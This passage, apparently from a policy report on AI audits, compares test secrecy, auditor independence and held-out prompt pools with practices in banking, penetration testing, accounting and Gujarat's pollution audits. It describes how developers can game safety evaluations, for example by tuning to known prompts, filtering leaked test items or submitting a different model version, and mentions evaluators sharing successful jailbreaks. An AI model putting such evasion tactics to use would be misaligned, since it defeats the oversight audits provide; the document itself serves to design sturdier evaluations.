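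Secrecy can also be unfair, because developers rarely start with equal knowledge. A large developer may employ former evaluators and remember the test items from audits of its previous three models. A newcomer knows only what the evaluator publishes, so publishing more narrows the gap.

These are good arguments for telling developers a lot, but hardly any of them requires showing developers the actual test items before the official test. The evaluator can run the official test, reveal the failures, let the developer fix them and then retest on new items. Developers can also wait until after the official test to appeal faulty questions. The main drawbacks are the need for another set of items and some delay, which is a reason to schedule the official test well before the planned release.

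### Lazear's model of when to announce a test

Evaluators rarely have time to test everything, so they must also decide whether to say which parts they will examine. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, by the economist Edward Lazear (2006), compares exams to speed traps. Police cannot watch every road. If they hide, drivers slow down everywhere when the risk of a fine is high enough. When the risk is too low, drivers speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce where they are, since drivers will at least slow down there.

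Suppose an auditor's policy covers ten categories of harmful request, but the auditor has time to test only two. Each tested category that the developer fails delays its launch, which costs it $1 million. If the auditor picks two categories at random and keeps them secret, each has a 20% chance of being tested. Leaving one unrepaired then costs the developer $200,000 on average, so a developer that cares only about money will repair it if the repair costs less than that. If the auditor announces the two categories, the developer loses $1 million for each of them it leaves unrepaired and nothing for neglecting the other eight.

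| Cost of repairing one category | Categories repaired if the choice is secret | Categories repaired if the auditor announces two |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 2 |
| $400,000 | 0 | 2 |
| $1.2 million | 0 | 0 |

The auditor can also compromise. If each repair costs $400,000, the auditor could publish a shortlist of four categories and secretly pick two of them to test. Each category on the list then has a 50% chance of being tested, so neglecting one costs the developer $500,000 on average, and the developer repairs all four. If the penalty were raised to $2.5 million per failure, the auditor could secretly pick two from all ten categories. Neglecting any one would still cost $500,000 on average, so the developer would repair all ten.

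Lazear concluded that pupils who find learning difficult need to know exactly what a test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for more able pupils. By the same reasoning, unpredictable tests suit a large developer for which repairing faults costs little compared with failing an audit. A small firm facing expensive repairs may ignore a small risk that a fault will be found but respond to a specific requirement.

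The model covers incentives, but the auditor also has to consider what the result will mean. Two categories picked at random are a very small sample of all ten, while results on two announced categories reveal almost nothing about the other eight. The example also assumes that the developer can pass only by making a real repair. That is roughly true if the auditor announces only the category "fraud", but a developer who receives the fraud prompts themselves might pass by adding a $5,000 filter that catches them.

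### Penetration tests and how clients prepare for them

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system hires specialists to attack it and find weaknesses before criminals do. Owners usually know the date and much of the method in advance, and most prepare.

A penetration test starts with a contract that lists the systems in scope, the dates, any forbidden techniques and whom to call if something breaks. The client may give the testers only a web address, or it may supply user accounts, diagrams and source code to save them time learning the systems. The testers map the systems, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. If they get into one machine, they see what else they can reach from it. Their report describes each weakness, how serious it is and how to fix it. The client makes repairs, and the testers often return to check them.

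Before the testers arrive, a sensible client installs overdue updates, deletes former employees' accounts and fixes the problems listed in last year's report. It may also run an automated scanner and find that 12 of its servers, three of them in scope for the test, use a library with a known flaw. Updating all 12 is remediation, because attackers can then no longer exploit the flaw on any of them. Updating only the three in scope is test-specific tuning, because it leaves the other nine vulnerable but would produce the same clean report.

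Other preparations improve the report without fixing anything:

- The client may narrow the scope. If it excludes an old payroll server because everyone knows it is vulnerable, the testers will leave it alone but criminals won't.
- It may offer a tidied copy of the system. A fresh installation lacks the forgotten accounts, hurried settings and odd connections that build up in a system people use every day.
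- It may alert the defenders. Security staff who know the dates will watch their screens more closely, and may block in minutes an attack that would normally go unnoticed for weeks.

Each of these can have a legitimate reason. A hospital shouldn't let strangers attack the machines keeping patients alive, and a copy may be the only safe place to try a destructive technique. Alerting the defenders does little harm if the client only wants to know about flaws in its software. The problem arises when the report draws a broader conclusion than the test justifies, such as that the company is secure or would notice an intruder. A 2008 guide from NIST distinguishes between overt tests, which the technical staff know about, and covert tests, which senior managers approve without telling the technical staff. It describes overt tests as cheaper, less risky and more common, but covert tests as a better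 indication of everyday security.

AI audits can go wrong in the same ways. A developer could narrow the scope by excluding a chatbot's voice mode. Arena's voters judged a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one the public received, much as testers might attack a tidied copy of a system. And if a developer's safety depends partly on employees who look for misuse and close accounts, a test they know the dates of mostly measures how well they work during the test.

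### Secret tests of European banks

European financial authorities run tests that keep the defenders uninformed. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a common framework for these tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that has applied since January 2025, makes them compulsory for financial firms that authorities select, normally at least every three years. The tests are called threat-led because specialists first research who might attack a particular bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the live systems that support the bank's critical functions.

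A bank can't keep such a test secret from everybody, because somebody has to sign the contract, protect customers if a system starts to fail and prevent a call to the police. The rules give this job to a small *control team* inside the bank. Outside it, only the bank's top management, the testers, the threat researchers and the authority may know, and only as far as they need to. The staff who defend the bank must not know until the control team tells them, after an attack phase of at least 12 weeks. Planning and research come before the attack phase, so the few people who know have to keep the secret for considerably longer than 12 weeks.

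The bank therefore knows the rules, the method and roughly how often it will be tested. Only the timing and the scenarios are secret, and only from the people whose everyday behaviour the test is meant to measure. After the test, there is no reason to keep them secret. The testers must report within four weeks, and then they and the defenders review the attack together so that the bank can work out what it missed. TIBER-EU gives no pass or fail, so the bank has less reason to game the exercise. A regulator that needs a yes-or-no decision would lose that advantage.

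The test still depends on trusting the control team, because its members work for the bank and could warn a colleague. The rules also let the team help testers who get stuck, perhaps by giving them an account they might have stolen given more time. This saves time, but readers need to know about the help, because reaching the payment system shows less about the bank's security if the testers were helped to get there.

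The full procedure would be excessive for a set of prompts sent to a frozen model. It makes more sense for testing whether an AI company would notice someone stealing its model's weights or using hundreds of accounts to plan a cyberattack. A few executives and lawyers could know about the test while the monitoring team worked as usual.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Each year, the Federal Reserve stress-tests large American banks by using its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must have, meaning funds from shareholders that can absorb losses. The recession scenario corresponds to the test items in an AI audit, and the models correspond to the grader.

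The banks objected that they couldn't inspect the models used to grade them. According to the journalist John Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit complained that opaque models had produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve issued two proposals, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarised. One asked for public comment on the models and on a process that would let the public comment on each year's scenarios and on important model changes. The other published the proposed scenarios for 2026. The Federal Reserve's formal notice (2025) also included guides for choosing more of the scenario's variables, which would make future scenarios easier to predict.

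Supporters of disclosure argued that a bank should be able to challenge a model that determines how much capital it needs, and that outside experts would find mistakes. Banks could also plan better if they could predict the result.

The Federal Reserve had explained the risks in 2019, when it decided against full disclosure. A bank that has the models can change its business in ways that improve its result without reducing its risk. Suppose the published model predicts the same loss on every office loan of a given size relative to the building's value. The bank can sell the safest of these loans, which pay the least interest, and keep the riskiest. Its official result stays the same while its true risk rises. If several banks do this, they may end up holding the same kinds of loan. They may also copy the official model instead of thinking about risks it leaves out.

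Disclosure can also make a test slow to change, because a regulator is more likely to let a model become outdated if every revision needs a round of public comment. Before 2008, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had published its whole stress test in its rules. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2015 that the test had missed the companies' growing risk because the regulator had left the model unchanged for years and used too mild a fall in house prices. These flaws were enough to make the test fail without the companies gaming it.

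In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios "substantially similar" to the published ones, though a staff memo describes smaller shocks to certain securities and commodities. The Fed also kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. In June, Kyle Campbell (2026) reported in American Banker's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital had fallen less in the test than in any year since a 2020 reform. The preview could explain this result, but so could the smaller shocks or healthier banks. Because the Fed kept the buffers unchanged, the banks also had less to gain that year from tuning to the preview.

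The Federal Reserve finalized the changes on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1, as Campbell reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). It will ask for comments every year on the scenarios and important model changes, and it will average each bank's two latest results when it sets the buffer. Bao (2026) reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

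That reduction would not show that disclosure had made the test more accurate. If a bank's results vary independently from year to year, averaging two years' results halves the typical change in its requirement, even if the models stay secret. Michael Barr, the governor who voted no, warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, called the exercise increasingly hollow, according to Bao. Appel would rather use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions than use them to set capital requirements. The real evidence will come in an actual recession, when we can see whether banks' losses are close to what the published models predicted or far above it.

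An evaluator can get some of the benefits of disclosure without giving anyone time to rehearse if it publishes the criteria only after the thing being tested can no longer be changed. A bank whose September loans are being stress-tested can't change them when it sees the scenario in November. Likewise, an AI developer could submit a frozen model, and the evaluator could then publish the marking guide and invite objections before scoring. This works best for one round, because if the evaluator uses the same grader next year, the developer will have had a year to adapt to it.

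### What AI evaluation institutes share and withhold

Government AI institutes have written more about what to keep from the public than about what to tell developers before a test. Their July 2026 guide comes from the network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members represent nine countries and the EU. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as the network's first completed best-practice document, written to support third-party evaluators.

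The guide suggests keeping a benchmark's questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination. It covers automated tests, mainly of what models can do, and leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, where developers have the best reason to ask for the prompts that worked. It also sets no rule on what an institute should tell a developer beforehand.

The International Network's guide gives its most detailed advice on overfitting to evaluators. They often adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability, and can accidentally fit these to the test. The guide tells them to divide the items into three sets: two to five items for exploration, about 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the result they report. Evaluators could also let developers see the tuning items but not the others. Reporting on fewer items makes the result less precise. For a model that scores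 near 50%, using 125 items instead of 500 widens the margin of error from 4.4 to 8.8 percentage points either way. The guide notes that the number of items in a set usually matters more than the percentage.

The Canadian post published by ISED accompanies this guide and gives more detail on who should receive which information. Evaluators could securely send successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to the model's developer or to government institutes. The public would get a general description of the test, perhaps with synthetic examples. The post does not say how much of a test to withhold, and it does not distinguish between telling the developer before the official run and telling it afterwards. That timing matters more than almost anything else for rehearsal. SecureBio's terms are more specific than the guide or the post.

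An institute may also be unable to keep its tests secret from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of testing private models do not adequately protect both sides' information, especially the evaluator's. When prompts pass through the developer's servers, withholding live items works only if the developer keeps no copies or the evaluator retires the items after one run.

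### Giving every model the same preparation

Some researchers have proposed that if an evaluator can't stop developers from preparing their models, it should prepare every model equally before comparing them, rather than rely on secrecy.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chatbots. They define "training on the test task" as using any knowledge of an evaluation's tasks during training. This includes practice on similar questions but not on the test's own answers, and they regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

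The researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

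To check this explanation, the team trained copies of older models on the same material. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the team trained both groups on the material, the difference almost vanished again.

Another experiment isolated the effect of question format. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, are normally scored by which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead when scored that way, but they did much better than older ones when the researchers listed the options as a multiple-choice question in the style of MMLU. The questions were the same, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The newer models were better at multiple choice, which is a good reason for evaluators to vary the format of their questions.

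The newer models' practice may still have been useful. Many customers want a model that can do arithmetic, though few need one to pick between lettered options. If a modest amount of fine-tuning removes a lead, the ability behind it took little training to add, but a customer who uses the model as sold still benefits from it.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. The extra training raised the average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks would put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved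 for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Unequal preparation therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks, at least for these models, none of which had more than 14 billion parameters.

The method needs suitable training data and permission to fine-tune the model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning at test time, so it needs no separate training data. This brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together and did not change the rankings on two benchmarks that already agreed. Permission is harder to get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that outside evaluators can often only query a model, and they put fine-tuning in the highest of their three levels of access.

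Equal preparation measures what a model could do after training, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential. Tamarisk's insurer, however, wants to know how the chatbot behaves in the form customers will use. If the auditor first trained the chatbot to refuse harmful requests, the test would measure the auditor's training. The method suits tests of dangerous abilities in models that anyone can download, because an attacker can fine-tune those models too. For these models, a low score before fine-tuning may only mean that the developer hadn't trained the model on that kind of task.

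## Separating the adviser from the examiner

An evaluator's rules about what a developer may see do little good if someone who knows the test also sells practice for it. Suppose Tamarisk had bought its March mock audit from the firm that audits it in October. The firm could then corrupt the October result in two ways.

A firm that runs both the mock audit and the real one can leak what the real one will test. Its staff know the 500 prompts, the grader and the questions they plan to ask in interviews. A consultant can pass some of this on without handing over a prompt. For example, spending half of a two-day mock audit on requests framed as fiction would be a strong enough hint that the real audit will include them.

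The other is to judge its own advice. Suppose the firm told Tamarisk in March to have two employees review flagged conversations every week. In October the firm has to decide whether that is enough. If not, it has to tell a paying client that its earlier advice was bad. This conflict can arise even if the firm reveals nothing about the test, so a prior-access record could show no problem.

These problems need different remedies. If Tamarisk buys its advice from another firm, the auditor doesn't have to judge its own advice, but a consultant at that firm may have worked for the auditor last year and remember the prompts. If the auditor keeps the prompts from its own consultants, it prevents the leak, but its examiners still have to judge their colleagues' advice.

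### What existing rules forbid

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, tries to stop auditors from checking their own work. Section 201 bars a listed company's auditor from also selling it certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations and internal audit. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the company's audit committee, the independent directors who appoint and oversee the auditor. Under Section 206, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

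ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for organisations that certify management systems, goes further. Clause 5.2 bars certifiers from offering management-system consultancy to anyone, including companies they don't certify. A person who has advised a company must wait two years before working on its certification. Certifiers also can't suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper if the client hired a particular consultancy.

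The standard distinguishes consultancy from ordinary explanation by how specific the help is. A certifier may explain what a clause means or teach a general course, but it may not write a client's procedures or tell the client how to fix a particular fault. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to these requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

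The 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 27006, a similar standard for information security, allows a limited pre-audit in which the certifier visits solely to find out whether the client is ready. The certifier must not make recommendations that amount to consultancy, so the client gets a list of gaps but no instructions for closing them. The certifier also can't use the visit to justify a shorter certification audit.

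Article 31 of the EU AI Act covers *notified bodies*, the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. They must be independent of the system's provider and of its competitors. Their managers and assessors can't help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do anything else that might compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. Article 31 sets no waiting period between advising a provider and assessing its systems. Its reach is also limited, because the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves, and notified bodies don't certify general-purpose models.

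The US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how contractors protect sensitive information. Its 2024 rule bars people from taking part in a company's second-level certification if they helped prepare that company for any CMMC assessment in the previous three years. It is unclear whether running a mock assessment counts as preparation. On a strict reading it does, because any practice run prepares the company for the real one. On a looser reading, it would count only if the assessor explained how to meet the 110 requirements, rather than just marking each as met or not met. A contractor that wants the same firm for the mock assessment and the certification should settle this question before it buys the mock assessment.

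SOC 2 practice is the most permissive. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on how well a company's controls protect its customers' data. Under the American accountants' code of conduct, the firm that writes the report may first do a readiness assessment. The client must make all management decisions, assign a competent person to oversee the work, and accept responsibility for the results. For example, the accountants may point out that nobody reviews access rights, but they can't run the reviews themselves. Using one firm for both jobs saves a small company from paying a second firm to learn its systems, but it relies on the accountants to judge fairly whether the client acted on their findings.

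| Rules | Can the examiner also advise the client? | Waiting period | Limited pre-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley | Not on the listed services; others need approval | One year before an auditor takes a top finance job at the client | No specific provision |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | No management-system consultancy | Two years for individuals | Under ISO/IEC 27006, a readiness check without advice |
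| EU AI Act, Article 31 | No consultancy that could compromise independence | None stated | No specific provision |
| CMMC | Not if it helped the company prepare | Three years | Unclear for mock assessments without advice |
| SOC 2 | Yes, if the client makes the decisions | None for readiness work | Full readiness assessment |

### The accusations against Delve

A dispute over Delve, which sells software that helps companies prepare for compliance audits, shows what could go wrong under the SOC 2 arrangement. In March 2026 the anonymous critic DeepDelver (2026) accused the company, in *Delve*, of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. Corporate Compliance Insights describes an allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors. According to Inc., Delve's clients had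 received an email in December 2025 with a spreadsheet that allegedly contained hundreds of leaked reports.

Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selective screenshots.

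Similar wording would not prove the accusation, since companies that use the same software and templates will describe their controls in similar ways. It would be much more serious if someone had written the test results before the auditor tested anything. A customer relying on such a report could ask the auditor for the dates of its tests and evidence it collected itself. The same requests would work for an AI audit in which the developer had used preparation software.

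### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave banks almost unlimited previews of their evaluations. A bank would pool loans or bonds and sell the rights to the repayments in slices. The top slice was the safest because it was paid first, and the bank earned more if a larger share of the pool was rated AAA, the top rating. Standard & Poor's distributed the software it used to rate many of these deals, so a bank could keep changing the pool and rerunning the model until the AAA slice was as large as possible under the model.

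Banks could also ask several agencies for provisional ratings and hire the most generous one. An agency usually lost most of the fee if it wasn't hired, so agencies had a reason to give generous ratings.

In a 2009 study of securities backed by company loans, Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found that most of the slices were rated AAA, while the average loan was rated only B+. The lower slices absorb losses first, so this gap doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. But the deals were very uniform, which suggests that banks were building them to fit the rating model.

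The agencies' own judgement was also a problem, and keeping the model secret would not have prevented it. In a 2012 study of 916 deals, John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one leading agency often approved a larger AAA slice than its main model supported. The agency made larger adjustments to deals that did worse on the model, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades.

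*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two earlier studies of rating agencies that point to commercial pressure. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

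The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has since tightened its Rule 17g-5. An agency can't rate a security after advising the issuer on how to structure it. Analysts who determine ratings can't negotiate fees, and an agency can't rate a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. An issuer of structured debt must also let rival agencies see the information it gives the agency it hired, so that they can publish their own ratings.

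The rule still allows previews. An agency may tell a bank what the agency's model produced for a proposed deal and explain why, as long as it doesn't recommend changes. The ban on recommendations stops the agency from grading its own advice, but an AI auditor that adopted the same rule would still need to limit the number of previews.

### The leak of KPMG's inspection list

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of each large accounting firm's audits and keeps the selection secret until shortly before the inspection. After poor inspection results, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB. Between 2015 and 2017, senior KPMG staff used these connections to get confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

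According to the SEC's 2019 order, KPMG staff then reviewed some of the listed audits and revised the files after the firm had issued its audit reports. KPMG reported the leak to regulators in 2017 and dismissed six people, five of them partners. It later admitted the facts in the order and paid a $50 million penalty.

Reworking a file can correct a real mistake, so some of this work may have improved those audits. But the inspectors wanted to learn about all the firm's audits. Suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, 40% of them have serious flaws, and inspectors choose 50. If the firm reworks only those 50 and cuts the share with serious flaws from 40% to 10%, the inspectors see a large improvement, but 38.5% of all the firm's audits still have serious flaws.

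KPMG and the PCAOB were separate organisations with no consulting contract between them. The information reached KPMG because people changed employers and kept in touch with former colleagues. The one-year wait in section 206 of Sarbanes–Oxley did not apply to inspectors who joined audit firms, because it covers auditors who join their clients. An AI evaluator faces the same risk whenever an employee who knows its private test items leaves for a developer or a consultancy. A cooling-off period helps only if the evaluator replaces those items before the period ends.

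### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The system had several of the usual safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed false reports.

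Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

From 2009 to 2011, the researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. It had four parts:

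- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

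Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old system. The table shows how many soot and dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

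Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they were more willing to report violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. Plants knew the dates of ordinary audit visits under both systems and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. Duflo and colleagues expected this to be more common under the new system, which would make that system look less effective than it was.

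Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. The effect came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average is also sensitive to a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

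The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise their timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks the readings. If nobody checks, an assigned auditor can take a bribe on top of the fixed fee.

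3ie (2019), a funder of development research, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors and each plant pays a fixed fee. A company can pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor or bargaining over the fee. However, the experiment tested payment from a central pool, so it is weaker evidence for a system in which each plant pays for its own audit.

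During the debate over Sarbanes–Oxley, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's old rules are also a warning against relying on rotation alone. Audit firms there had to stop auditing a plant after three years, but the next firm also depended on the plant for its fee.

### Independence rules for AI auditors

AI audits mostly resemble Gujarat's old system. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, the next is review by a second team with the same bosses, and the third is review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest grade is for an auditor that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. The paper places most third-party audits of algorithms one step below the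 top. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that these audits did not readily meet the condition that auditors be independent, although over 66% of those it covered were concepts or proposals.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, borrows many of its proposals from finance. Auditors would have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess, keep audit work strictly separate from consulting, and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. An oversight body modelled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

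AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, prohibits payment that depends on the audit's results. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still worry about getting the next contract. AI evaluators also usually need the developer's permission to test its next unreleased model, so even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer has a reason to stay on good terms. A legal right of access would remove this pressure, but changing who pays would not.

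### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or some combination. They don't yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

They see promise in insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. Tamarisk's insurer, for example, would have to pay claims if the chatbot caused more harm than the audit predicted. This incentive is weaker for very large disasters. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 million or $5 billion. An insurer keen to win Tamarisk's business might also accept a lenient audit.

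A regulator's fund that pays randomly assigned auditors would be closest to the Gujarat experiment. Its fee would have to cover the actual cost of testing, or auditors would have to cut corners. Under any payment model, a price well below that cost is a warning sign, and readers can check for it without understanding the test.

### Too few experts for strict separation

The strongest objection to these rules is that they could exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. The evaluator Apollo had about 15 to 20 employees and METR had 21 to 50. Many other experts hold shares in the developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for the shortage by requiring independent external evaluations only if the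 developer can find qualified evaluators. This exemption is realistic, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard.

Limits on the share of an auditor's revenue that can come from one client are hard to apply in such a small market. In other fields, the limit is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from five frontier developers and had no other income would get 20% from each. It would need ten such clients to meet a 10% limit, and there may not be that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for other kinds of client.

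They also propose exceptions for individuals. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. Lead auditors could not hold direct shares in the company, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. The lead auditor could also sign the findings personally, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

These exceptions seem reasonable, but the shortage is a weaker argument for letting an organisation grade its own advice. Two evaluators can cover two developers without either grading its own advice. The first coaches Tamarisk and audits its rival, and the second does the reverse. Neither may give its coaching client any private test items that the other will use. The two evaluators might go easy on each other's clients, so a government institute or university should repeat a random sample of their tests,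 as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

The arrangement fails when only one organisation has the necessary expertise, which could happen in a field such as biological weapons. That organisation should then stop coaching and keep auditing, because a developer can find general safety advice elsewhere more easily than it can find another credible examiner. The organisation can still report faults after the official run, as long as it leaves the repairs to the developer.

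AI systems could do some of the auditing and ease the shortage, but they can undermine independence in a way that contracts don't reveal. If the auditor's AI and the developer's AI use the same underlying model, they may share blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes this with the probability p_A that the audited system misses a fault, the probability p_B that the AI auditor misses it, and the correlation ρ between the two. The chance that both miss it is

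p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B))

If the adviser and the auditor each miss 10% of faults and their errors are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, even though the auditor is as accurate as before.

A shared grading model also makes it easier to rehearse. If a consultant grades Tamarisk's practice answers with the same model that the official auditor uses, Tamarisk can learn what the official grader accepts, even if the consultant and auditor are unrelated companies and nobody leaks anything. The auditor should ask which models the developer and its consultants used to grade practice answers, then either use a model from a different family or have people regrade a random sample.

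## Building held-out and rotating tests

Even an independent auditor needs questions the developer hasn't practised on. A single secret list won't last, because each use can expose more of it. A more durable design divides a large pool of items into practice, official and reserve sets. The auditor runs the official set where the developer can't read it, limits attempts, and replaces items as they become exposed.

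### Writing the pool and splitting it

If an auditor writes 500 prompts this year and 500 more next year, the second batch will probably be harder or easier than the first. It is safer to write a large pool at once and split it at random. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that runs industry benchmarks, did this for version 1.0 of its safety test AILuminate. Three suppliers wrote prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and privacy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Half the prompts imitate a user who asks openly for something harmful, and half imitate one who adds a simple excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The suppliers' contracts bar them from selling the same prompts to anyone else.

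MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from this pool, a practice set and an official set. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can request all of it. The official set is confidential. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and monitor for overfitting.

The prompts were split at random, so the two sets should be almost equally hard, and a model that does better on the practice set has probably been tuned to it. With 12,000 prompts in each set and a failure rate near 3%, a comparison would usually detect a gap as small as 0.6 percentage points. Ghosh and colleagues left all results out of their paper, so it doesn't show whether any model had such a gap.

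With a random split, the same suppliers write both the practice and official prompts, so a developer who learns the suppliers' habits from the practice set will also do better on the official one. An auditor could reduce this problem by keeping one supplier's prompts out of the practice set.

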